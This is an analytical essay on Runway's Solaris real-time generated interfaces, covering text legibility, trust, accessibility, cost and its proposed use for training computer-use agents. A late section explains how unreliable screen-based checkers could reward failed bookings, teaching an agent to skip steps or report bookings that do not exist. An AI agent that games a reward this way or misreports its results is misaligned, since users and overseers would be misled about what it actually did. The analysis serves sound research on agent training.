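Compression can damage small letters before a video model generates anything, because the model works on latents, which are compressed versions of the frames. A common design turns each block of 8 by 8 pixels into a short list of numbers. With three color values per pixel, a block starts out as 192 numbers. *oboro* (2025), a paper on training an image generator with limited data, gives the compression ratio as 48 to 1 for the image model SDXL, which keeps four numbers per block, and 12 to 1 for FLUX, which keeps 16. It adds that people often blame the denoising network for illegible text that the compression may have caused.

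A digit 14 pixels high and 8 wide covers about two blocks. The first design has to use roughly eight numbers to record whether the digit is a 3 or an 8.

Larger blocks save computation but make small text harder to reproduce. The *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) compares several encoders that use blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. The weaker ones blurred characters and merged their strokes, and with 32-by-32 blocks they reduced the text to noise. The Qwen encoder kept letters recognizable at both sizes, so heavy compression doesn't rule out small text. Developers also have to keep the latents compact and easy for a diffusion model to learn, according to the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026).

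The video model then has to draw the right words. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VTR-Bench*, tested 11 video models on 300 prompts that specified the exact text to show in a 10-second clip. They measured the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of words in the intended text, and $S$, $D$ and $I$ count the wrong, missing and extra words. The researchers cap the rate at 1. The best model, Wan3.0, had a rate of 0.250 overall and 0.215 in scenes with user interfaces. In a 40-word order summary, a rate of 0.215 would mean eight or nine mistakes. Eight of the 11 models had rates of 0.88 or higher.

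Showing the requested scene and motion well didn't guarantee accurate text. Kling v3.0 and Seedance2.5 did almost equally well on scene and motion, but their word error rates were 0.979 and 0.641, respectively.

None of these models had to respond to a user in real time. Solaris does, so it has to generate its frames in a few denoising steps and would probably need extra training to match the best of them. One option is to fine-tune it on videos full of text. *Video Text Preservation with Synthetic Text-Rich Videos* (2025) reports that this was enough to get coherent text from an existing video model, whereas many techniques that help image models take too much compute to use on video.

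Runway suggests a hybrid in which an image model would draw text-heavy views whenever a short pause is acceptable, and the video model would handle continuous interaction. For example, when a shopper opened the size chart, the showroom would pause while the image model drew it.

Huang and colleagues tested something similar with the video model MiniMax H3. An image model drew the first frame, and MiniMax H3 animated it. This cut the word error rate from 0.447 to about 0.33. The rate fell to 0.302 when they added an AI agent that checked the results and requested new attempts. The researchers removed the first frame before scoring, so these figures measure only the text in frames MiniMax H3 generated.

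The hybrid should therefore work best if the video model doesn't alter the size chart. But a static chart is also the easiest thing to build as a web page. A browser would spell every word correctly, and the shopper could enlarge or copy the text.

### Trust

Clearly rendered text can still be false. Runway writes that in teaching or commerce, "a convincing wrong answer is worse than no answer."

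In the combustion lesson, a student drags a flame onto different materials. Alaluf and colleagues describe the reactions as "physically plausible", which is a lower standard than correct. Magnesium burns with a brilliant white light, and copper compounds turn a flame green, but a video model trained mostly on candles and campfires might draw an orange flame for both. Steel wool would be a harder test, because it gains weight as it burns in air. A model trained on a lot of footage of burning wood might show the scale going down. The student probably wouldn't notice any of these mistakes, because they are still learning the correct answers.

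Runway's current remedy is to control the starting frame. A designer can compose it from real product photos and reference material, so that it shows a shirt the shop sells. This protection weakens as soon as the picture changes. If the shopper tries on the shirt and turns around, the video model has to make up the back unless it has a photo from that side. It might leave out a large logo, and the shopper wouldn't know until the shirt arrived.

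Even details that were visible at the start can change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TextVBench*, gave six video models 200 sets of reference pictures, including product packaging and phone screens, and asked for videos that preserved the text. They scored accuracy, $S$, by comparing the text in each frame with the original, and stability, $T$, by comparing it from one frame to the next. The combined score is:

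$$\text{TextVScore} = 100 \times \frac{2ST}{S+T}$$

Text can score well for stability but poorly for accuracy. In a related test, where the text came from a prompt, a sign that should have read "Bakery Corner" kept appearing as "Corner". It scored 0.95 for stability and 0.50 for accuracy, which gives a combined score of about 65.

The model that best preserved text from the pictures scored 56.5. The five models with results broken down by amount of text averaged 77 when the reference had one to five pieces of text and 35 when it had more than 15. Crowded pictures also tend to have smaller text and busier layouts, and the text-recognition software makes mistakes, so the number of pieces may not explain the whole drop. Still, a page of products with names, sizes and prices easily has more than 15 pieces of text, and starting from a real photo wouldn't keep them all correct.

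Runway is also working on supplying verified information throughout the session, such as reference images, product data and documents. This would give the system the right price, but the video model could still draw the wrong one. A separate program could read the price from each frame and compare it with the shop's data. Checking before the frame appeared would add to the delay, but if the check came afterward, the shopper might briefly see a wrong price. The program could also catch an orange copper flame only if someone had given it the correct color, green.

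### Long sessions

*Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), an essay by World Labs, another developer of world models, draws a distinction between two kinds of model that helps explain what can go wrong over a long session. A renderer outputs pixels for people to look at, while a simulator outputs the state of a world in a form that programs can also use. A renderer can draw a city that looks flawless from above but doesn't work when someone tries to drive through it.

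Solaris's video model renders the interface, and small errors in its pictures can build up. A blue shirt might turn purple over ten minutes even though the cart still correctly lists a blue one. The system can also lose the session state, in which case the shirt looks right but the shoes the user added are missing from the cart. The first problem calls for more stable rendering and the second for a more reliable record of the session, so fixing one wouldn't fix the other.

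To limit drift, the system could occasionally return to a stored picture, perhaps when the shopper moves to another room. But an old picture can bring back an old state. Suppose Solaris keeps its first frame but drops other old frames, as GWM Worlds 2 does, and the shopper paints a white wall green, then spends several minutes in another room. When they return, the model might have no frames left that show the green wall, but it would still have the first frame, which shows the wall as white.

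The session state needs somewhere else to live. Runway calls the long-term memory of GWM Worlds 2 "imperfect" and says that getting the most out of the model can require an external program that tracks the state of the world. For a shop, the facts could go in three places:

- **A database** should hold anything that has to be exact or that other people can change: product codes, sizes, quantities, prices, discounts, stock and orders. If another customer buys the last medium shirt, nothing in this shopper's session would reveal it.
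- **The language model** could hold things that survive a paraphrase. It might remember that the shopper is dressing for a wedding, likes loose clothes, and means the second jacket when they ask for "that one".
- **Saved frames** could hold details that are hard to put into words, such as the folds of a scarf or the exact position of a lamp.

This split would also let a shopper come back the next day. The database would restore the cart, and Solaris could generate a new showroom around it. The lamp might be in a different place, but the shoes would still be in the cart.

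### Accessibility and integration

A screen reader is a program that reads the screen's contents aloud or sends them to a braille display. It usually works from information that the browser provides, not from the pixels. In an online shop built with code, for example, the browser can provide a control's name ("Medium"), role (radio button) and value (selected).

The *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines*, published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), include a basic requirement that software be able to determine the name and role of every control and to read and set any value that the user can set. If Solaris sends its frames to the browser as video, the browser can report only one element, the video itself. A blind shopper could learn that the page has a video but not that the video shows a shirt in three sizes.

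Version 2.2 of the guidelines also requires an alternative to dragging, such as a series of clicks, unless the drag is essential. A prompt might fix this in Solaris by letting the shopper click the shirt and then the person. Users must also be able to operate everything with a keyboard and to pause movement that starts by itself, lasts more than five seconds and runs alongside other content. The pause rule could apply to scenery that Runway designed to feel alive. The missing names and roles are harder to fix with a prompt, because the video model's only output is a picture.

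The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025 to online shops that sell to consumers in the European Union, as well as to consumer banking, e-books and some other services. It requires websites and apps, including the steps for identification and payment, to be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust, which are also the four principles of the W3C's accessibility guidelines. Service businesses with fewer than ten employees and no more than €2 million in annual turnover or assets are exempt. Larger ones can claim that a requirement would be a disproportionate burden, but they have to document why. A large retailer would struggle to justify a Solaris shop with no accessible alternative.

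One alternative would be an ordinary coded version of the same shop. Another would have Solaris's language model keep a list for screen readers, with the name, role and value of everything in the scene. The list would have to change whenever the picture did.

Generated video might make computers easier to use for some people. In the talk *Generative Video at the Speed of Light* (AI Engineer, 2026), Keegan McCallum points out that working with AI involves a lot of reading, and that some people find this difficult or learn better from pictures. McCallum founded uRun, which runs live video models for other developers. It is reasonable to hope that video would help these people follow a lesson or use a room planner, but McCallum presented no tests of this, and video wouldn't help someone who can't see the screen.

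Other users would have similar problems with software that needs to read the page. A browser can translate a coded page, search it for a word, or fill in an address. A password manager checks the site's address before it offers a password, which protects people from fake login pages. A form that exists only as a picture has no fields for these tools to find. Solaris could draw a convincing login box, and a criminal could use a similar model to draw a fake one.

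### Cost

Runway hasn't published a price for Solaris, so any estimate has to come from other systems.

In the talk, McCallum said that $10 buys about three hours of continuous video from most of the new live models. At that rate, about $3.33 an hour, a five-minute visit would cost about $0.28 and a million such visits about $278,000. AI Engineer notes that McCallum gave no billing conditions or rates for particular models. McCallum also has an interest in making live video sound affordable, because uRun sells the computing it runs on.

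Runway's own prices are higher. Runway's *API Pricing & Costs* lists what developers pay for its models, with each credit costing one cent:

| Basis for the estimate | Five-minute visit | A million visits |
|---|---|---|
| McCallum's figure for live video models | $0.28 | $278,000 |
| Runway Characters, real time | $1.02 | $1.02 million |
| Gen-4.5, ordinary video clips | $36 | $36 million |

A session with Characters costs two credits at the start and two more for every six seconds. That price also covers the conversation, and a list price isn't the same as Runway's own cost. Characters needs four GPUs per user, so its price comes to about $3 an hour for each GPU. McCallum's main example, Helios, runs on one GPU, so much of the difference between the estimates in the first two rows may come from the number of GPUs. Runway hasn't said how many Solaris uses.

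The price of Gen-4.5, the model Solaris started from, allows another rough check. If Runway's "orders of magnitude cheaper" means at least 100 times cheaper, and if prices follow costs, five minutes of Solaris would cost $0.36 or less.

For a shop, the cost per order matters more than the cost per visit. If 2% of visits lead to an order, each order has to cover the cost of 50 visits. That is about $14 per order at McCallum's figure and $51 at the price of Characters, which would wipe out the profit on most shirts. A car maker or a furniture shop could absorb the cost more easily.

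The service would also need enough GPUs for busy periods. At four GPUs per user, 10,000 simultaneous shoppers would need 40,000 GPUs, many of which might be mostly idle the next morning. GPU costs also continue while a shopper answers the phone, unless the system detects the pause and replaces the live video with a still picture.

### Buying a shirt

A complete purchase shows where each of these needs comes in:

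| Step | What a generated scene could do | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a shirt | Show the racks and let the shopper move things around | The shop's current products and stock |
| Try it on | Draw the shirt on the shopper's photo | Real pictures of the shirt from several sides |
| Pick a size | Illustrate a tighter or looser fit | The shirt's measurements and the stock in each size |
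| Put it in the cart | Show it dropping into a bag | A record of the product, size and quantity |
| Check the total | Very little | Exact prices, tax and delivery charges, as real text |
| Sign in and give an address | Very little | Secure fields and an identity check |
| Pay | Nothing | The bank's approval of a specific amount |
| Get a confirmation | Show the bag on its way | A saved order number and a receipt |

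The generated scene is most useful in the first two steps and still helps in the next two, but even there a flattering picture could mislead shoppers. Well-fitting clothes are common in photos and videos, so the video model might show a medium shirt fitting everyone who tries it on, leaving the shop to pay for the returns.

A wrong picture could do the most harm during payment. In recordings of online shopping, a click on "Pay" usually leads to a thank-you message, so a video model that learned from such recordings might draw that message even if the bank hadn't approved the payment. The shopper would leave believing that the order was on its way. In a coded shop, the developer can make the message depend on the bank's reply, and can give each order its own number so that a second click doesn't charge the card twice.

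European payment rules provide one safeguard. For most online payments, the bank has to verify the customer in two ways, for example with their phone and a fingerprint, and tie the approval to a particular amount and seller. If Solaris drew a price of €45 and the shop charged €49, the bank's own screen would show €49, but the customer would still have to notice the difference.

### Combining generated scenes with code

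Runway already sells a product, Characters, that combines generated video with ordinary software. The developer guide *Tool calling* describes two ways for a generated avatar to trigger code. A tool in the browser can display a caption or another element over the page. A tool on the developer's server can look up real data and send it back for the avatar to use in its speech. In the guide's example, the server fetches an order's status and delivery time from a database.

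According to Runway's *Client tools*, an avatar can use browser tools to click a real button, scroll to a section of the page or highlight something with a pulsing outline. If a customer asks about the premium plan, a coded window with the details can open while the avatar keeps talking, and the window's text never goes through the video model.

A shop built on Solaris could work in much the same way:

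1. The shopper drags the blue shirt into the bag, and the video model shows it moving.
2. The language model interprets the drag and asks the shop's server to add that product to the cart.
3. The server checks the stock, saves the item and returns the new total.
4. Ordinary code displays the cart and the total in a panel beside the scene.
5. A click on "Pay" opens the shop's normal checkout.

If the shirt is out of stock, the server refuses the request in the third step, and the panel can display the reason. The picture may already show the shirt in the bag, so the video model would have to redraw it on the rack. But the shopper wouldn't pay for a shirt the shop doesn't have.

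This design also helps with accessibility, because the panel and the checkout have the names, roles and values that a screen reader needs. The showroom would still need a coded equivalent, such as a product list. The design also lowers the cost, from $1.02 to $0.22 at the Characters rate if the scene runs for only one minute of a five-minute visit.

Coded elements would be harder to place inside the generated scene than beside it. A panel at the side of the screen is simple, but a price tag that hangs from a moving sleeve is not, because the code has no record of where the video model has drawn the sleeve. Someone would also have to write and maintain both halves. The hybrid gives up Runway's idea that the entire frame becomes the interface, but it keeps the direct, visual play with objects that people have seen working.

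The Rundown also considers short visual experiences for designers, retailers and educators a plausible place to start. It expects generated interfaces to compete with coded interfaces that are also improving.

### Runway's forecasts

Runway has much larger ambitions. Three months before Solaris, Runway's *How Real-Time Video Generation Is Changing Online Interaction* (2026) predicted that live video would replace typing into a box as the normal way to use the internet. The Solaris announcement adds predictions about apps, shops and tutorials.

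Generated interfaces may well replace the screens of separate apps, as Runway expects. But a banking app also gives access to an account, and a bank is responsible for the money in it. A generated interface that replaced the app would still need permission to use the account, and the customer would need to know whom to call when a transfer went wrong.

In the second forecast, a storefront reshapes its products, layout and colors around each visitor while preserving the brand. This could help a visitor find a shirt but make it harder to find that shirt again later. People learn where things are, and those who use screen magnifiers or have trouble remembering often depend on a stable layout. The shop would also need a recording of the customer's session to settle a dispute over a price, because no one else may have seen the same screen.

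Tutorials seem the most natural use for a generated interface. Runway imagines lessons that draw the next step in the learner's own surroundings and adapt when the learner does something unexpected. A picture of the learner's own sink, with the right pipe moving, could be much more useful than a general diagram. But verified material is least likely to exist for those unexpected moments, and a beginner would have trouble spotting a mistake. A mistake hardly matters in a lesson on choosing a paint color, but someone would have to check every step of a lesson on wiring a socket.

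Runway responds to such objections by saying that the remaining obstacles look "increasingly like solvable engineering problems". It expects generated interfaces to become faster, more coherent and more controllable with each new model, as generated images and video did.

For text, the evidence partly supports this. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Wan2.2-5B, a small model from 2025, got almost every word wrong, with an error rate of 0.996. Wan3.0, which came out in August 2026, got about three-quarters right. The two models differ in more than age, but the large gap suggests that developers haven't reached a limit. Better models should also reduce visual drift and make each minute of video cheaper.

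Other needs don't depend on image quality. A screen reader can't find a button in even a flawless video, and a perfectly drawn receipt doesn't prove that the bank moved any money. These are engineering problems too, but databases, accessibility interfaces and payment systems already solve them, so Runway needs to connect Solaris to those systems.

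## Could generated interfaces train computer-use agents?

Runway describes Solaris as a new way to train computer-use agents, which are AI systems that operate software through its screen, mouse and keyboard. In Runway's example, an agent practices on one hotel website and learns where that site puts the calendar and the "Book" button, then fails on another hotel website with a slightly different layout. Runway argues that Solaris could show the agent a new layout every time, including ones no designer has drawn. The agent would then have to learn how booking works, because remembering the position of a button wouldn't help.

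Neither Runway's post nor its paper reports an agent trained in Solaris, so the idea is still a proposal. But other researchers have tested parts of the argument by measuring how well agents use software and what kind of practice improves them.

### Do the best agents still struggle?

Runway writes that even the best language models struggle with basic tasks such as booking a hotel or ordering groceries. As evidence, Alaluf and colleagues cite *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 108 tasks that are far from basic and take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to follow a guide, find the right amount among messy receipts, check email and bank records, and react to a new message that arrives partway through. The agents work on real desktops with 31 self-hosted websites, and the tasks average 27 checkpoints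 each.

In the original tests, the best agent passed every checkpoint on 20.6% of tasks. Newer models have roughly doubled that rate. The later results below come from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard and from Steel.dev, which collects AI companies' self-reported scores. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints an agent passed.

| Model | Tasks fully completed | Partial score | Source |
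|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | Yuan and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Yuan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Steel.dev |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because the benchmark's August release changed some tasks and their grading, and Anthropic modified both again for its Fable 5.1 run. Snorkel AI also lists a second result for Claude Opus 5 at the same effort setting, 31.4%, without explaining the difference. Even this lower result is well above the original best. The leaderboard has no entries for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the current best may be higher.

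Agents do much better on short tasks. In the older OSWorld benchmark, a typical task takes a person about two minutes. In early August, weeks before Runway announced Solaris, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the top agent at 90.2%. On live websites, Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports 80% for the same Claude model on 100 tasks, at a cost of about $581. So Runway's statement was already outdated for many basic tasks, although an agent that fails one time in five still isn't ready to book hotels unsupervised.

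*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) graded agents on more than 2,800 intermediate goals and found that some still made basic errors when clicking. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this test, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld.

But Yuan and colleagues found that agents struggled with long tasks because they forgot instructions, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. Basic control wasn't the limiting factor. The agents had the most trouble with facts that weren't on the screen, such as an employee number in an old report. Practicing on many different layouts wouldn't necessarily help with these problems.

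The researchers say agents need to get better at using screens that keep changing, like a booking page with moving pop-ups. This finding favors Runway because a Solaris screen never stops changing, but only six of the 108 tasks test this skill.

### What must a training environment supply?

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times and a checker gives each attempt a reward. Training then makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. For this to work, the environment has to respond correctly, remember what the agent did, return to its starting point, and let the checker recognize success. Microsoft's *Echoverse*, a project that builds practice apps for agents, meets these needs with ordinary code and a database. Here is how a coded hotel site and Solaris might each handle them:

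| Need | Coded hotel site | Solaris |
|---|---|---|
| Correct consequences | The site rejects a date that is already taken | The video model draws a likely next screen |
| State that persists | The database stores the booking | Recent frames and the language model's record may preserve it |
| A way to reset | A program restores the saved database | The session can restart from the same image, but later frames may differ |
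| A check of success | A program looks up the booking | A checker reads the screen or the language model's record |

Resetting matters because training compares attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent makes the same clicks twice, but Solaris happens to draw a "sold out" message the second time. Training would discourage those clicks even though the agent did nothing wrong. NeuralOS, the earlier model that imitates an Ubuntu desktop, could also serve as a practice environment, but it would have the same problem and offer little variety in layout.

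### When a failed booking earns a reward

Checking whether the agent succeeded is the hardest part to get right. Suppose the task is to book a double room for March 12 to 14, and the agent clicks "Book" without entering a card number. A coded site can reject the booking. If the site is badly written and shows a confirmation anyway, the checker can still see that the database contains no booking.

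If an agent tries to make a booking without entering a card number, the video model in Solaris might still draw "Your booking is confirmed." A checker that reads the screen would reward the attempt, and the agent would learn to skip the card number. The checker could also mark a correct booking as a failure if the confirmation shows a garbled date.

A small rate of false confirmations can do a lot of damage. Let $q$ be the share of attempts that really succeed, and $f$ the share of failed attempts that end in a convincing confirmation. If the checker rewards every real success as well, the share of rewarded attempts that actually failed is:

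$$\frac{(1-q)f}{q+(1-q)f}$$

If $f$ is 20%, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time gets about 12% of its rewards for failures, while one that succeeds 10% of the time gets 64% of its rewards that way. The reward is therefore least reliable on hard tasks, where the agent has the most to learn. The rate $f$ would probably also rise during training, since the agent would repeat the mistakes that most often produced a confirmation.

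Checking the language model's record instead of the picture wouldn't help if the record listed a booking after every click on "Book".

As with the shopping cart, a better design would use ordinary code to keep the record. A booking program would determine whether the booking went through, the checker would read that program's database, and Solaris would draw the result in a new style each time. One program could then support thousands of different-looking hotel sites. This seems the most promising way to use Runway's idea, although Solaris would still have to draw dates and error messages correctly.

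Coded environments have faulty checks too. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In most of those cases the checker had rejected a valid result, and in the rest the task was broken. Checkers can also accept wrong results. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the task is to find the shortest walking route. If the checker verifies only the places along the way, an agent can get credit for a driving route.

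A fault in coded software remains until someone fixes it. In EchoStay, Microsoft's practice hotel site, a broken control for the number of guests prevented correct bookings from registering. Fixing it raised the share of affected bookings that an agent could complete from 48% to 78%. A false confirmation in Solaris might appear in one attempt and not in the next, and there would be no line of code to fix.

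### Does variety make agents more adaptable?

Echoverse has twelve practice worlds. Ten imitate whole apps, such as email, banking and health records, and the other two each drill one kind of control, either date pickers or search filters. One of the apps, EchoStay, has 23 database tables and uses real Airbnb listings. In the email app, a sent message appears in the recipient's inbox.

To create the training data, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 attempted tasks in these worlds and a checker kept the successful attempts. A much smaller model with 9 billion parameters then learned to imitate them. Its average score across fourteen tests rose from 36.5% to 67.1%, compared with 80.7% for GPT-5.4. The project's paper, *Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues), reports a further gain from reinforcement learning in five of the worlds, from 58.8% to 68.0% on a separate set of tasks. Part of the reward came from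 a model that judged screenshots, so reading the screen can be useful alongside a database check.

Most of the fourteen tests used apps or controls that the small model had trained on. Its gains on live websites were smaller, from 66.5% to 71.5% on the WebVoyager benchmark and from 40.5% to 43.4% on Online-Mind2Web.

The date-picker experiment comes closest to testing Runway's argument. Microsoft trained the model on six kinds of date picker in ten settings, such as scheduling and insurance, then tested it on those and on ten unfamiliar kinds, including scroll wheels and calendars for fiscal quarters. Its score rose by 22.6 points on the familiar kinds, from 60.0% to 82.6%, and by almost as much on the unfamiliar ones, where it rose 20 points, from 34.0% to 54.0%.

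This result contradicts Runway's claim that agents trained on coded interfaces can't adapt to slightly different ones. But it supports Runway's proposed remedy, because the model practiced on the same control in many forms. Microsoft found a similar pattern with whole apps. Increasing practice attempts from 6,400 to 20,000 in the same worlds hardly changed the WebVoyager score, while adding new worlds kept improving it.

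All of that variety came from code. AI agents can now write much of this code and reuse existing programs. *Gym-Anything* (2026) describes a system in which several agents turn ordinary software into practice environments by writing setup scripts and checking and correcting one another's work. Solaris would have to offer something these methods can't, and visual variety alone may not be enough.

Microsoft also found that poor practice can make an agent worse. It compared a "shallow" world of short, self-contained tasks with a "deep" one, where an early choice limits what the agent can do later. Both worlds covered the same subjects as two live sites, Allrecipes (recipes) and Hugging Face (AI).

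| Live site | Before training | After the shallow world | After the deep world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 80.0% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Hugging Face | 48.0% | 48.0% | 65.0% |

These tests are small. Hugging Face had 37 tasks, so the 17-point gain is about six tasks, and the five-point changes on Allrecipes could easily be chance. Still, the results point to a risk for Solaris. If a generated hotel site loses the chosen dates before the payment page, the agent's early choices no longer matter, and the task becomes shallow in Microsoft's sense, even if the site has many layouts.

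### Previewing the next screen

Generated screens have already helped agents in a different way, by letting them preview their actions. In *ViMo* and the *Computer-Using World Model*, the agent proposes several actions, the model generates the screen that would follow each one, and a language model picks the action with the best result.

ViMo predicts the next screen of a phone app. It first covers the text on the current screen with blank boxes so that the image model doesn't have to draw letters. A diffusion model then predicts the next screen with its boxes in place, and a language model generates the text for each box. ViMo was trained on about 18,000 actions from 19 apps. In live tests, previews from ViMo raised the share of tasks an agent completed from 33.19% to 40.95%.

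The Computer-Using World Model does the same for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, in two stages:

$$\Delta_t = f_{\text{text}}(s_t, a_t), \qquad \hat{s}_{t+1} = f_{\text{image}}(s_t, \Delta_t)$$

The first model takes the current screen and a possible action and describes in words how the screen would change. The second edits the screen to match that description, producing a prediction of the next screen. Solaris divides the work similarly. In one example, an agent that had to add a password to an Excel workbook previewed three clicks and chose "Protect Workbook" because that preview led toward the goal.

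Previews raised task scores only slightly, from 45.6% to 47.2% for GPT-4o and from 39.0% to 41.9% for a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B. GPT-4.1-mini did worse with both the picture and the written description than with no preview, possibly because the two sometimes conflicted. The researchers also found that agents benefited more from knowing that a menu had opened than from seeing its icons drawn precisely. If so, the visual richness that Runway promotes may matter less to agents than to people.

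The model's errors do much less harm when an agent uses it to preview actions than when the agent trains on it. If the model wrongly predicts that clicking "Book" leads to a confirmation, an agent previewing the action may make one bad click, but the real site then shows an error and the agent can try something else. An agent training in the generated interface sees only the false confirmation, and training builds the mistake into its weights.

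Training also requires predicting the results of more actions in a row. A preview covers one action, while many Echoverse tasks take five to twenty. If a model got each response right 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get through a five-action task without an error 77% of the time and a twenty-action task 36%.

### How to test Runway's claim

A fair test would train copies of the same agent with the same method, tasks and budget. One would practice in Solaris and another in coded apps like those in Echoverse. A third could use the combined design, with Solaris drawing the screens for a coded booking program. Comparing the three would show whether any benefit came from the generated pictures and whether any harm came from unreliable outcomes.

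Researchers could run the test once with equal attempts and once with equal spending, because the same number of attempts may cost more in Solaris than in coded apps. Coded apps can run on ordinary processors, while Solaris needs GPUs. Using the price of Runway Characters as a stand-in, 20,000 five-minute attempts in Solaris would cost about $20,000.

All the agents would then use real software that none of them had seen in training, including several hotel sites with different layouts. The researchers would need to install their own copies so they could look up each booking in the database. They should also test each agent on interfaces like the ones it practiced on, because Runway's claim is about how much performance drops on unfamiliar ones. Finally, they should count how often an agent reports a booking that doesn't exist, to see whether false confirmations in training had taught it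 to do so.

The test would have to be large. With 200 tasks and success rates near 50%, the difference between two agents' success rates would have a standard error of about five percentage points, as big as Echoverse's gain on WebVoyager. With 1,000 tasks, it would fall to about 2.2 points, provided the tasks were spread over many sites. Each kind of training would also need several runs, since two runs of the same training can produce agents of different quality. Runway would have good evidence for its claim if, for the same money, agents trained in Solaris completed more of the unfamiliar tasks than agents trained in coded apps.
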